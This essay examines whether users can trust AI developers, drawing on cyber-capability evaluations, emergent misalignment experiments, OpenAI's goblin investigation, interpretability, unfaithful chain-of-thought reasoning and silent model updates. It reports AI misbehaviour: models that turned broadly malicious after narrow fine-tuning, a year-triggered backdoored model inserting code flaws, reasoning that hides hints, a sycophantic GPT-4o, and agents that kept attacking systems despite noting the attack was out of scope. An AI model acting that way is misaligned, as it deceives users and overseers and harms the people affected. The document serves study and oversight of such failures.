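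*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which has tracked such capabilities since 2023. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute thought would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to finish a second simulation. Neither simulation had active defenders or any penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say how the model would do against a well-defended target.

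A forecaster who had followed earlier models would have expected one as good at cybersecurity as Mythos Preview, but later. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Mythos Preview scored roughly seven months ahead of the straight line that models had followed since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 3 to 13 months. On the central estimate, extending that line would have predicted a model this good around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the line.

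The index mostly measures skill at building attacks from known flaws. Epoch AI found it harder to say whether Mythos Preview was also much better at discovering flaws. Reports of serious flaws rose sharply in April and May at organisations including some that used the model, but Anthropic had set aside up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of these flaws with that much searching. The maintainers of one heavily checked program learned of only one flaw, a minor one.

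Anthropic also looked for a change in the trend of general ability. On its own index, progress in the period up to Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. The estimate for Mythos Preview had wide error bars because few of the tests were hard enough for the model, and Anthropic did not know whether the faster progress would continue.

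The ability was therefore not a complete surprise. Testers had been watching for it for years, and the best estimate is that it arrived about seven months earlier than expected. Anthropic learned how strong the ability was by testing the model before deciding who could use it. Foresight only requires knowing what a model can do before release, so a developer can get it by testing when forecasting fails. A careless developer might have released the same model to everyone.

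### Emergent misalignment

Testing finds only what somebody thinks of testing for. In early 2025, a team that included Jan Betley and Owain Evans, of the non-profit Truthful AI, came across a tendency that few people had thought of. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the experiment. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, by training the finished model further on a smaller set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for simple code and received code with a security flaw that the answer did not mention.

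The model learned to write flawed code, as the team expected. But when they asked it about other things, it praised Nazis, recommended that AIs enslave humans and suggested that a woman tired of her husband give him muffins laced with antifreeze. The team called this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow bad behaviour had produced bad behaviour across many unrelated subjects.

The model gave misaligned answers about 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, and 20 per cent of the time on eight questions they picked afterwards for their interesting results. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how the model behaves in general. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers.

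Evans (2025) explained in an April talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, how the team narrowed down the cause. When the researchers trained a model on secure code, they found no misalignment, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce it. They also tried prompts in which the user asked for insecure code and gave a reason, such as a lesson on security, and found basically no misalignment. The code was still flawed, but nobody was deceiving the user. A third comparison used a model trained to comply with harmful requests. It behaved quite differently from the insecure-code model, which still refused most such requests.

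The comparison with requested code gave a different result when Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, repeated it on a much smaller model. The versions trained on undisclosed flaws gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8 per cent for the versions trained on the same code with an educational purpose. Those rates are low enough that the reversal may not mean much, but they show that the result depends on the model.

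In a post called *finding emergent misalignment*, Betley describes how the team nearly missed the effect. OpenAI's automatic checks rejected the training file until he cleaned it up. He then asked the trained model, for no particular reason, how well aligned it was with human values, and it rated itself lower than the original model had. A colleague suggested checking whether it really was less aligned. They got the first clearly misaligned answer by asking a question about humans and AIs. The final wording of that question produces such answers only about 5 per cent of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, the effect was so weak that Betley thinks the team would probably have missed it.

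*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result. Its experiments suggest why the broad change occurs. A model can learn to misbehave only in the narrow domain, but general misbehaviour fits the training examples more efficiently and is more stable. Evans told Qureshi (2026) in an interview that he still had no full explanation by mid-2026. He suspects that the training changes the character the model plays, and that a generally malicious assistant is a more familiar character than one who is kind except when writing Python.

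### How common the effect is and whether anyone can predict it

OpenAI researchers soon found the effect in other settings. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports that they produced it by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and by using reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples removed the misalignment, and the researchers could sometimes see signs of it in a pattern of activity inside the model before ordinary tests detected it.

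These experiments used deliberately bad data, but a deployer is more likely to be careless than malicious. For example, the firm that sells the architect's agent might fine-tune a developer's model on old business correspondence without reading all of it. When Wang and colleagues trained models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the training had left the fine-tuned model slightly incoherent. Models that learned to exploit the scoring of real coding tasks showed no broad misalignment, but they deceived more and sabotaged oversight more. Ordinary business use therefore looks less dangerous than the original experiment, though not free of risk.

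The effect also varies widely between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion weights. The misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the coding task. Stopping early avoided the misalignment in five of the seven runs where it occurred, while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore call it an avoidable side effect of training rather than an unforeseen risk. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that some of the reported effect may come from superficial features of the training data and from the choice of tests.

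Those doubts are reasonable, but the effect has persisted under better controls. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models with 13 sets of bad training data. For 12 of the sets, they also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. They also found that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment could go wrong in very different ways, for instance in how much they deceived or discriminated. A developer that knows only the overall rate does not know which failures to prepare for.

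Researchers can now predict part of the effect before they train the model. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test question lay from the training examples in a model's internal representation before the model had the bad training. The closer a question was, the more malicious the answers to it tended to be after training. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean that malice always fell as distance rose. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that activity inside a model before fine-tuning could also predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Such methods could help a developer that suspects a problem in its data, but they would not have helped anyone in 2024, because nobody would have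 known to look for one.

### Foreseeing kinds of failure

A drug company cannot predict which patient will get a rash, and an aircraft maker cannot predict on which flight an engine will stop. People trust these companies anyway, and it seems unfair to demand more foresight from AI developers. An architect who uses an AI agent doesn't need to be told what it will do on a particular day.

But the drug company knows that some patients will get rashes, roughly how many, and what a doctor should do about it. The aircraft maker designs a twin-engined airliner so that it can keep flying on one engine. Both companies have identified a kind of failure, estimated how often it happens and prepared for it. An AI developer can do the same when the failure is familiar. It can foresee, for example, that an email agent might send a file to the wrong person. If the developer sees no such mistake in 3,000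 independent test runs, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand, provided the tests resemble real use.

Emergent misalignment makes that proviso hard to satisfy. In one of the experiments that Evans described to Qureshi, his team trained a model on recipes that included something poisonous if they contained seafood and were harmless otherwise. The model gave sensible advice when asked how to make money quickly, but when the question was about making money quickly in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Tests on ordinary subjects would not have revealed this, however many were run, and a tester would have had no reason to ask about maritime subjects.

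Anthropic foresaw the kind of ability Mythos Preview would have, but not how soon it would become so strong. The company had tests ready, but they turned out to be too easy. Its rules helped less, because the policy on catastrophic risks it had written in advance did not require it to withhold the model. The decision therefore rested on the company's judgement at the time.

With emergent misalignment, developers did not foresee even the kind of behavior that appeared. Any sensible developer expects training to have strange side effects, but can't work out from that general expectation which test to run or how often the model will fail. At most, the expectation justifies general precautions, such as giving a new model to a few users first.

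Drug companies have also failed to foresee harm. In the late 1950s they sold thalidomide as a sedative without knowing it would harm unborn children, and regulators later required them to test for such harm. Researchers found emergent misalignment in an experiment, before it was known to have hurt anyone, and within about 18 months they had ways to test for it and often to avoid it. On this evidence, AI developers can learn about new kinds of failure at least as quickly as drug companies did.

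But what they learn may go out of date sooner. A drug remains the same molecule, so each year of use adds to what people know about it. Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with a stronger model, Mythos 5, about two months later. Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment consistently only in the largest models they tested, so not finding it in one model is weak evidence that a larger successor won't have it. General-purpose models also have far more uses than a drug does. Sara Hooker, who leads a research lab at the AI company Cohere, told Quanta Magazine that the creator of such a model has seen only a fraction of its possible uses.

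The architect's trust in a careful developer therefore gives her fair reason to expect that her agent will seldom send drawings to the wrong client, because a careful developer will have looked for that mistake many times and a careless one may not have. She has much less reason to expect that the agent is free of tendencies nobody has thought to test for. A careful developer deals with those better than a careless one mostly because it releases models gradually, watches how they behave and acts on what it finds.

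## When developers cannot explain what a model did

A developer that watches its released models for trouble can fix what it finds only if it can work out why the trouble occurred. Suppose the architect's agent sends one client's drawings to that client's competitor, and she asks the company why. The company could offer her any of three things:

- the cause in training, for instance that the scoring favoured quick runs, and runs that skipped checking the recipient were quicker
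- the mechanism inside the network, meaning the calculations that turned her request and the contents of her inbox into that address
- the reasons the model states, for instance a sentence in which it puts the mistake down to both clients having a project called Mill Lane

An explanation of what a model did can mean the cause in its training, the mechanism that produced the behavior, or the reasons the model gives. It's possible to have one without the others. A doctor may know that a drug causes a patient's tremor without knowing how it acts on the brain, while the patient blames coffee. In 2026 a developer can sometimes find the cause in training and can describe parts of the mechanism. The developer can nearly always get the model to state reasons, but can't assume those are the real ones.

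### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually full account of a search for a cause in training. The company's models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. These increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

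The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found a lead. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, Nerdy, had a system prompt that told the model to use playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the models had only been copying an internet trend, the goblins would have been spread more evenly across its responses.

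The prompt explained some of this, but mentions of goblins had become more common from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in training was amplifying them. The company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs from the same tasks that did not. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It unintentionally favoured the creatures, tending to score outputs that mentioned them higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets the company audited.

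This still didn't explain why people who had never chosen Nerdy were seeing goblins. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases. It concluded that the habit had spread from the setting where training rewarded it to settings where training did not. Reusing the model's own writing could have contributed. If a developer rewards playful answers, and some of them contain goblins, the model will write more goblins. If the developer then uses some of that writing as examples for further training, the habit gets stronger. A search through the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

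OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy setting, it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex, and the company added an instruction to reduce these mentions.

Anyone who trusts OpenAI can take some comfort from this. The company investigated why its models were behaving oddly, largely by counting words and comparing scores, and found a cause it could act on. It also gained new tools for auditing models. The evidence about the reward is good, but the account of how the habit spread is more of an inference. A cleaner test would be to train the same model again without the reward. Such comparisons are practical in small fine-tuning experiments, such as those on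 emergent misalignment, but retraining a leading model from scratch costs far more.

A sceptic can point out that several months passed between the first clear sign and the diagnosis, and by then the next model was already in training. The goblin habit was also unusually easy to catch, because anyone can search for the word, most of the cases came from a single setting, and users found them funny enough to mention. Even so, no test score or training measurement revealed it. Flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025, is harder to count. If the architect's agent had a slight tendency to put off replying to clients who complain, each delay would look reasonable by itself, and there would be no word to search for.

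### Looking inside the network

OpenAI could trace the goblins to a reward without knowing which calculations inside the model produced them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network turns its input into its output, try to find those calculations. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that when a model summarises a financial document, its developers have no idea "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses certain words over others. He called this degree of ignorance essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

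Developers can record every number a model computes, but the numbers don't match individual ideas. A network has fewer neurons, its basic units, than concepts to represent, and most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated words. To address this, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the model's activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Many of these items, called features, correspond to something a person would recognise, such as hedging or music that expresses discontent.

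Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one of its medium-sized models, though Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. Researchers can check that a feature matters by turning it up. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can also follow features through a calculation. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas activates a feature for Dallas, which activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce Austin. Amodei believed models contain millions of such circuits, and researchers had found a small number of them by hand.

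Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, a goal that looks ambitious at the end of 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, concludes that current methods leave many behaviours only partly explained, work less well when conditions change and are hard to apply to the largest models. Their usefulness for safety is still debated.

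A sparse autoencoder is a stand-in for the model, and two networks can produce the same output by different calculations. If researchers search the stand-in for signs of deception and find none, that result may not hold for the model. Models are also becoming harder to check. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its safety methods, wrote that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would take new techniques. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him in a column on how little the leading companies understand of what they have built.

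### The reasons a model gives

Asking the model is much easier. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The architect's agent could show her a list of the steps that led to the wrong address, but the list is more text from the same network and may not describe the calculation that produced the mistake.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gathers evidence that a model's written reasoning often doesn't show how it reached its answer. In one experiment, researchers added a hint to the question, such as a remark that the answer is C. Models usually adopted the suggested answer and then justified it as if they had worked it out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a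 hint that the answer was 4, and the model wrote out a derivation that arrived at 4. When the researchers examined its internal computation, they found that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

Addition provides a more innocent example. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using something like a remembered table of approximate sums alongside more exact calculation. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school.

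All these models are old by now, and some researchers argue that tests with planted hints exaggerate the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews findings that the faithfulness of stated reasoning depends on the task and the form of the reasoning as well as on the model. It also separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how far an overseer can use the text to spot trouble. Stated reasoning can be very useful for that. After OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, investigators read one agent's reasoning and found a note that the attack was outside the intended scope, followed by a decision to carry on because the task was impossible and other agents were doing it. A reassuring note would be much weaker evidence than an incriminating one like this, because a model can write reassurance regardless of what produced the action.

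Many people who build with these models overlook the difference between a model's stated reasoning and its actual workings. Barez, Wu and their co-authors used an AI model to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 about chains of thought. In 21.7 per cent of them, the method or the case for safety depended on the stated reasoning being a true account of how the model worked. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medicine.

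### Whether trust needs an explanation

According to the argument against proxy trust, understanding a product is one of the things that lets its makers' care shape how it behaves. If developers can only partly explain what a model did, the strength of that argument depends largely on how much explanation trust requires.

von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, holds that trust is impossible without some transparency. To trust someone with a task, he argues, you need good reason to believe that they are competent and also that they will act on your behalf, and the second belief requires some idea of how and why they do what they do. Suppose an investor who cares about climate change gives money to a broker, who knows this and earns her a good return from coal. The broker has performed well, and the investor may still feel betrayed. A record of high returns would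 never have revealed the problem.

Von Eschenbach argues that people need the reason for a particular decision, in terms they can connect with their own interests, rather than a full account of the machinery. Seeing a scan of a friend's brain would not make anyone trust the friend more, and a patient can trust a doctor without studying the biology of the disease. Few users could follow even the simplified models that engineers build to supply such reasons, so he recommends a chain of trust in which the patient trusts the physician, who trusts a technician, who presumably understands why the system reached its result.

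This is very close to proxy trust, and its weak point is the technician, the last person in the chain. If the technician is relying on the model's stated reasons or on an incomplete map of its features, the patient has trusted a series of people, and even the last of them doesn't know why the model did what it did. The physician and the technician may still deserve her trust as honest and careful people, but being honest here includes admitting that they can't fully explain the model's behavior.

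Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, takes nearly the opposite view. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines they could not explain, and people with pacemakers check their pulse anxiously at first and gradually stop. Shen treats trust in an AI as a judgement about whether it will fulfil a "contract", meaning a stated standard of behaviour for a stated range of situations. The judgement is a conditional probability:

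P(the system fulfils the contract, given the evidence about its behaviour).

A behaviour certificate is a piece of evidence together with the conclusion it supports, such as a low error rate on fresh examples or a proof that rearranging the input cannot change the output. Anyone who can run the system at will, on any input, can collect as many certificates as the contract requires. Shen concludes that being able to run the system is enough to judge it, so looking inside is unnecessary. On most real problems, looking inside is not enough either, because a theory about a complicated program may be wrong, and somebody has to run the program to find out.

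Shen uses "trust" for what most philosophers call reliance, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call whatever trust adds to reliance the "extra factor". People can justify relying on an algorithm by scrutinising it. Under computational reliabilism, they accept that they cannot survey the algorithm and look for signs that it is reliable, including its technical robustness and its fit with established scientific practice. Neither approach supplies the extra factor. Durán and Pozzi give the example of a network that reportedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with 95 per cent accuracy. A judge who sentenced people based on its output would be acting unjustly however often it was right.

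Shen could reply that the contract should have included fairness, which people can test for. That reply works for any objection somebody thinks of in advance. But an explanation can reveal objections nobody thought of, and Shen grants that looking inside a model helps when people cannot specify the contract fully. In one of his examples, researchers find that an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it. They can then predict its mistakes on spoons without sauce and on sauce without spoons, before anyone has collected such pictures.

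Durán and Pozzi also object to relying on explanations. Engineers usually explain an opaque system with a simpler one, and nothing guarantees that the simpler one is accurate or was built honestly. A bank could commission a tool that makes its lending decisions look better than they are. Checking that tool requires another tool, which raises the same doubt. The regress stops only when people reach something they can inspect for themselves or decide to take a tool on faith. Interpretability researchers have already met the first step of this regress, because a sparse autoencoder doesn't fully match the model it stands in for.

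The architect can trust the company in the full sense only if it explains its own choices, such as why it shipped an email agent without a confirmation step. It can do that without understanding the network. She also needs evidence of how the agent behaves before she can rely on it. Shen's kind of evidence would be enough, but the architect can't gather much of it herself because she sees little beyond her own inbox, while the company can run the model as often as it likes. She therefore has to take the company's word for most of the certificates.

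### When explaining stops being worthwhile

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that people will sometimes have to trust because explanation fails, even between honest and willing parties. In their model, an explainer knows a number of concepts, N, and the listener already shares K of them. To explain something new, the explainer has to hit on a shared concept and build from there. Neither party knows in advance which concepts they share, so the explainer tries one at a time. In the easiest case, where the explainer can move from any concept to any other, the average number of attempts is

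N / (K + 1).

An explainer with 300 concepts, ten of them shared with its audience, needs about 27 attempts. With 3,000 concepts and the same ten shared, it needs about 273, so knowing more makes explaining harder.

Each attempt takes effort, and each failure suggests that the two have less in common than they had hoped. Suppose they start by treating every possible number of shared concepts as equally likely. The first attempt then has a 1 in 2 chance of working. After one failure the next attempt has a 1 in 3 chance, after two failures 1 in 4, and so on. If success is worth 100 to them and the effort of an attempt counts as 6, they should give up after 15 failures, because the sixteenth attempt has a 1 in 17 chance of working and so is worth less than 6. If they in fact share ten concepts out of 300, there is about a 59 per cent chance that they will give up without finding one, even though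 an explanation was available. People who are confident that they have common ground will keep trying for longer.

Truong and colleagues argue that the listener must then either reject what the explainer offers or accept it on trust. They don't think this is a good outcome, because someone who accepts a conclusion on trust cannot adapt it or pass it on properly, and a language model that produces smooth but spurious explanations may lead people to stop asking for real ones.

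This model of explanation fits an engineer who has ten minutes to explain a finding to the architect. It fits the engineer's own position less well, because it assumes that the explainer already has the explanation. For much of what a large AI model does, nobody has one. The failure of an explanation doesn't give anyone a reason to trust, either. The architect could check the agent's work or do without it, and if she uses it unchecked, her trust may be unavoidable in practice but still unwarranted. Truong and colleagues suggest that AI systems should earn trust through a record of reliable work in a particular field, so trust again depends on testing.

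### Medicines that nobody can explain

Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century, and researchers still disagree about how it works. Patients can reasonably take it anyway. Shen points out that medicine relies more on trials than on theories, and a trial can show a great deal about a treatment even when no theory explains it.

Suppose doctors toss a coin for each of 1,000 patients to decide who gets a new drug and who gets a dummy pill. The two groups will be much alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If 60 per cent of one group recover and 40 per cent of the other, the drug very probably made the difference, even if nobody knows how it works. The trial also measures the size of the benefit and the rate of common side effects. Doctors can reduce some of the remaining risk by monitoring patients. For example, they regularly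 test the blood of patients taking lithium, because the useful dose is close to a poisonous one.

A developer can run trials of this sort on a model, in some ways more easily than a drug company can. It can give a new version to a random half of its users and compare the results. It can also test both versions on the same case, whereas no patient can go through the same illness twice. Shen notes that a model will repeat its output exactly if the engineers hold the input and the random choices fixed. For routine email of the kind the developer has tested, an agent that nobody can explain might deserve the same sort of reliance as lithium.

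The comparison gets weaker as the agent moves away from what the developer tested. Trials provide evidence about patients like those who took part. Shen gives the example of early medical models that did well on one hospital's data, which led people to conclude wrongly that they would do well at another. Knowing a mechanism helps people predict what will happen in untested cases. A doctor who knows that aspirin stops blood platelets from clumping can expect it to worsen bleeding in an operation that no trial has covered. The architect's agent constantly faces untested cases as new clients write to it and new software connects to it, and some of what it reads may come from people trying to mislead it. A deployer can keep the agent's work closer to what was tested by restricting it to a few kinds of task, much as a regulator approves a drug for particular conditions.

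Unlike a pill, a model can also behave differently when it is being tested, because its input may show that it is in a test. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Someone who tested the model only on 2023 prompts could miss the flaws, however many tests they ran. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training against attacks often taught the model to hide it better.

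A simple statistical test on the model's internal activity showed with almost perfect accuracy whether the trigger was active. But the researchers had planted the trigger themselves, so they knew what to look for. Trials may miss an unknown flaw of this kind, and interpretability cannot yet rule one out.

Unlike a drug, a model can change after testing, and Barez and colleagues point out that this makes the test results less informative. Developers can retest each new version far faster than a drug company can repeat a trial, but the architect can use the results only if she knows which version is reading her email.

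## When a model changes without notice

The architect can't tell from the name on her screen which version is reading her email, because a company can keep a product's name while changing almost everything behind it. A silent update is a change that a company makes, without telling users, to a deployed model, its instructions or the way it is served. Sometimes the company thinks the change is too small to mention, and sometimes it made the change by accident and doesn't know about it.

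### What can change under one name

Besides swapping the weights, rewriting the system prompt or adding a safety filter, a company can change less familiar parts of the email agent while its name and appearance stay the same:

- the routing, meaning the software that sends each request to one of several models or groups of machines
- the precision of the weights, because a provider can save money by storing each weight with fewer digits, which engineers call quantisation (a model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 at 4 bits, but its answers may differ)
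- the serving software, which picks each word from the likely continuations, shortens long conversations and limits how long the model reasons

Companies nearly always announce a model with a new name. They also tend to report outages quickly, since failed requests are easy to count. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) records that on 27 November the company posted notice of a fault at 10:34 and of a fix at 10:40. Users hear much less about other changes. Companies that host open-weight models for others choose the default system prompt and how randomly the model picks its words, and according to *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, they usually document neither.

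Developers also offer dated versions of a model, called snapshots, mainly to firms that build products on it. A deployer that chooses a snapshot should keep the same weights until it decides to switch. The deployer's system prompt can still change, and so can the machines and software that the developer runs the weights on. Snapshots also expire. In 2023 OpenAI kept them for only a few months, as *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out, so deployers had to keep moving to newer ones. The architect gets whatever version her deployer has chosen, and may never learn which one it was.

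### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model in about a year, all under the same name. An update rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations in praise of hunger, which ChatGPT wrote.

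In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short notice published within days, OpenAI blamed itself for giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Its fuller and less flattering account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

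In OpenAI's tests before release, the update generally did well on standard sets of questions, and a small group of trial users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

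The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same signal it had just added to the training. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test that counts approval, so the trial was not an independent check on the new reward.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who used ChatGPT every day that week could have dealt with three configurations, all called GPT-4o.

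OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had said too little. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future, list their known limitations, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

A defender of proxy trust can point out that OpenAI cared enough to correct the model within about four days. OpenAI also volunteered that it had overruled its testers, which an outsider would have struggled to discover. But the fault was obvious and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so it was unlikely to go unnoticed. The architect's agent has far fewer users, and most of its possible faults would be harder to see.

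### How far answers shift between versions

Two years earlier, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) had measured the effect of updates by comparing the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 on the same tasks.

| What the researchers measured in GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct |
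| Programs that ran exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same programs after removing any text that was not code | 52% | 70% |
| Questions that required several searches | 1.2% correct | 37.8% correct |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% correct | 82.4% correct |
| Opinion-survey questions that it answered at all | 97.6% | 22.1% |

Many people took an early version of the paper as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the results showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability, because fine-tuning mostly changes how and when a model shows abilities it already has. The early version had also tested the models only on prime numbers. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite", and that neither was really checking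 whether the numbers were prime.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the drop from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent comes from this revised test. The two results probably conflict less than they seem to, because the critics left out every number with a factor below 30, whereas more than half of the composite numbers in Chen and colleagues' range are even. The March model may have recognised the easy composites and guessed at the rest. In June the model no longer wrote out its steps when the researchers told it to, and its average answer shrank from about 638 characters to four.

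The programs support the critics, because the June model wrote more correct code than the March model but wrapped it in formatting marks that stopped it from running. Someone pasting the code by hand would hardly notice, but a company whose software ran the output automatically would find most of it broken. The critics agreed that such changes do real harm, because users work hard to find instructions that suit a particular model, and an update can make those instructions useless. James Zou similarly said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to call the models better or worse in general.

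The medical questions matter most for someone who has used a model for a long time. GPT-4's score fell by only about four points, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed. At most, about 8 per cent of the questions went from right to wrong and about 4 per cent went from wrong to right. If a doctor had learned which questions the March model got wrong, some of that knowledge would have been out of date by June. A well-known trick for extracting forbidden answers worked on the June model 31 per cent of the time, down from 78 per cent in March.

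These were snapshots that OpenAI offered side by side, so the study measures how much an update can change a model, not how often companies hide updates. Simon Willison, a software developer who doubted that GPT-4 had declined, said in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced* (2023) that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here".

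### Checking whether a service runs the model it names

When one company serves another company's model, a user may not even be getting the model she is paying for. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a way to check from the answers alone. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects about ten answers to each prompt from both, and calculates

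distance = (agreement among the copy's answers) + (agreement among the service's answers) − 2 × (agreement between the two sets).

Agreement is the average number of positions at which two answers have the same character. Suppose the only possible answers are yes and no, which count as one character each. The trusted copy answers yes half the time, and the service answers yes 80 per cent of the time. Two answers from the copy agree with probability 0.5, two from the service with probability 0.68, and one from each with probability 0.5, so the distance is 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.18. If the service also answered yes half the time, the distance would be zero. Real samples vary by chance, so the auditor also works out how far apart two samples from the trusted copy would be, and fails the service only if its distance from the copy is clearly larger.

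In the summer of 2024 the researchers applied the test to 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Eleven of the services did not match Meta's weights. One of Perplexity's services differed from its named Llama model as much as that model differed from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only two companies disclosed using techniques that could alter the answers. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, but the researchers did not share the work with any provider before publishing it.

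A failed test doesn't show that anyone cheated. A provider might have compressed the weights, added a hidden watermark to the text or made a mistake in its software. Gao and colleagues could tell that the answers differed but not why.

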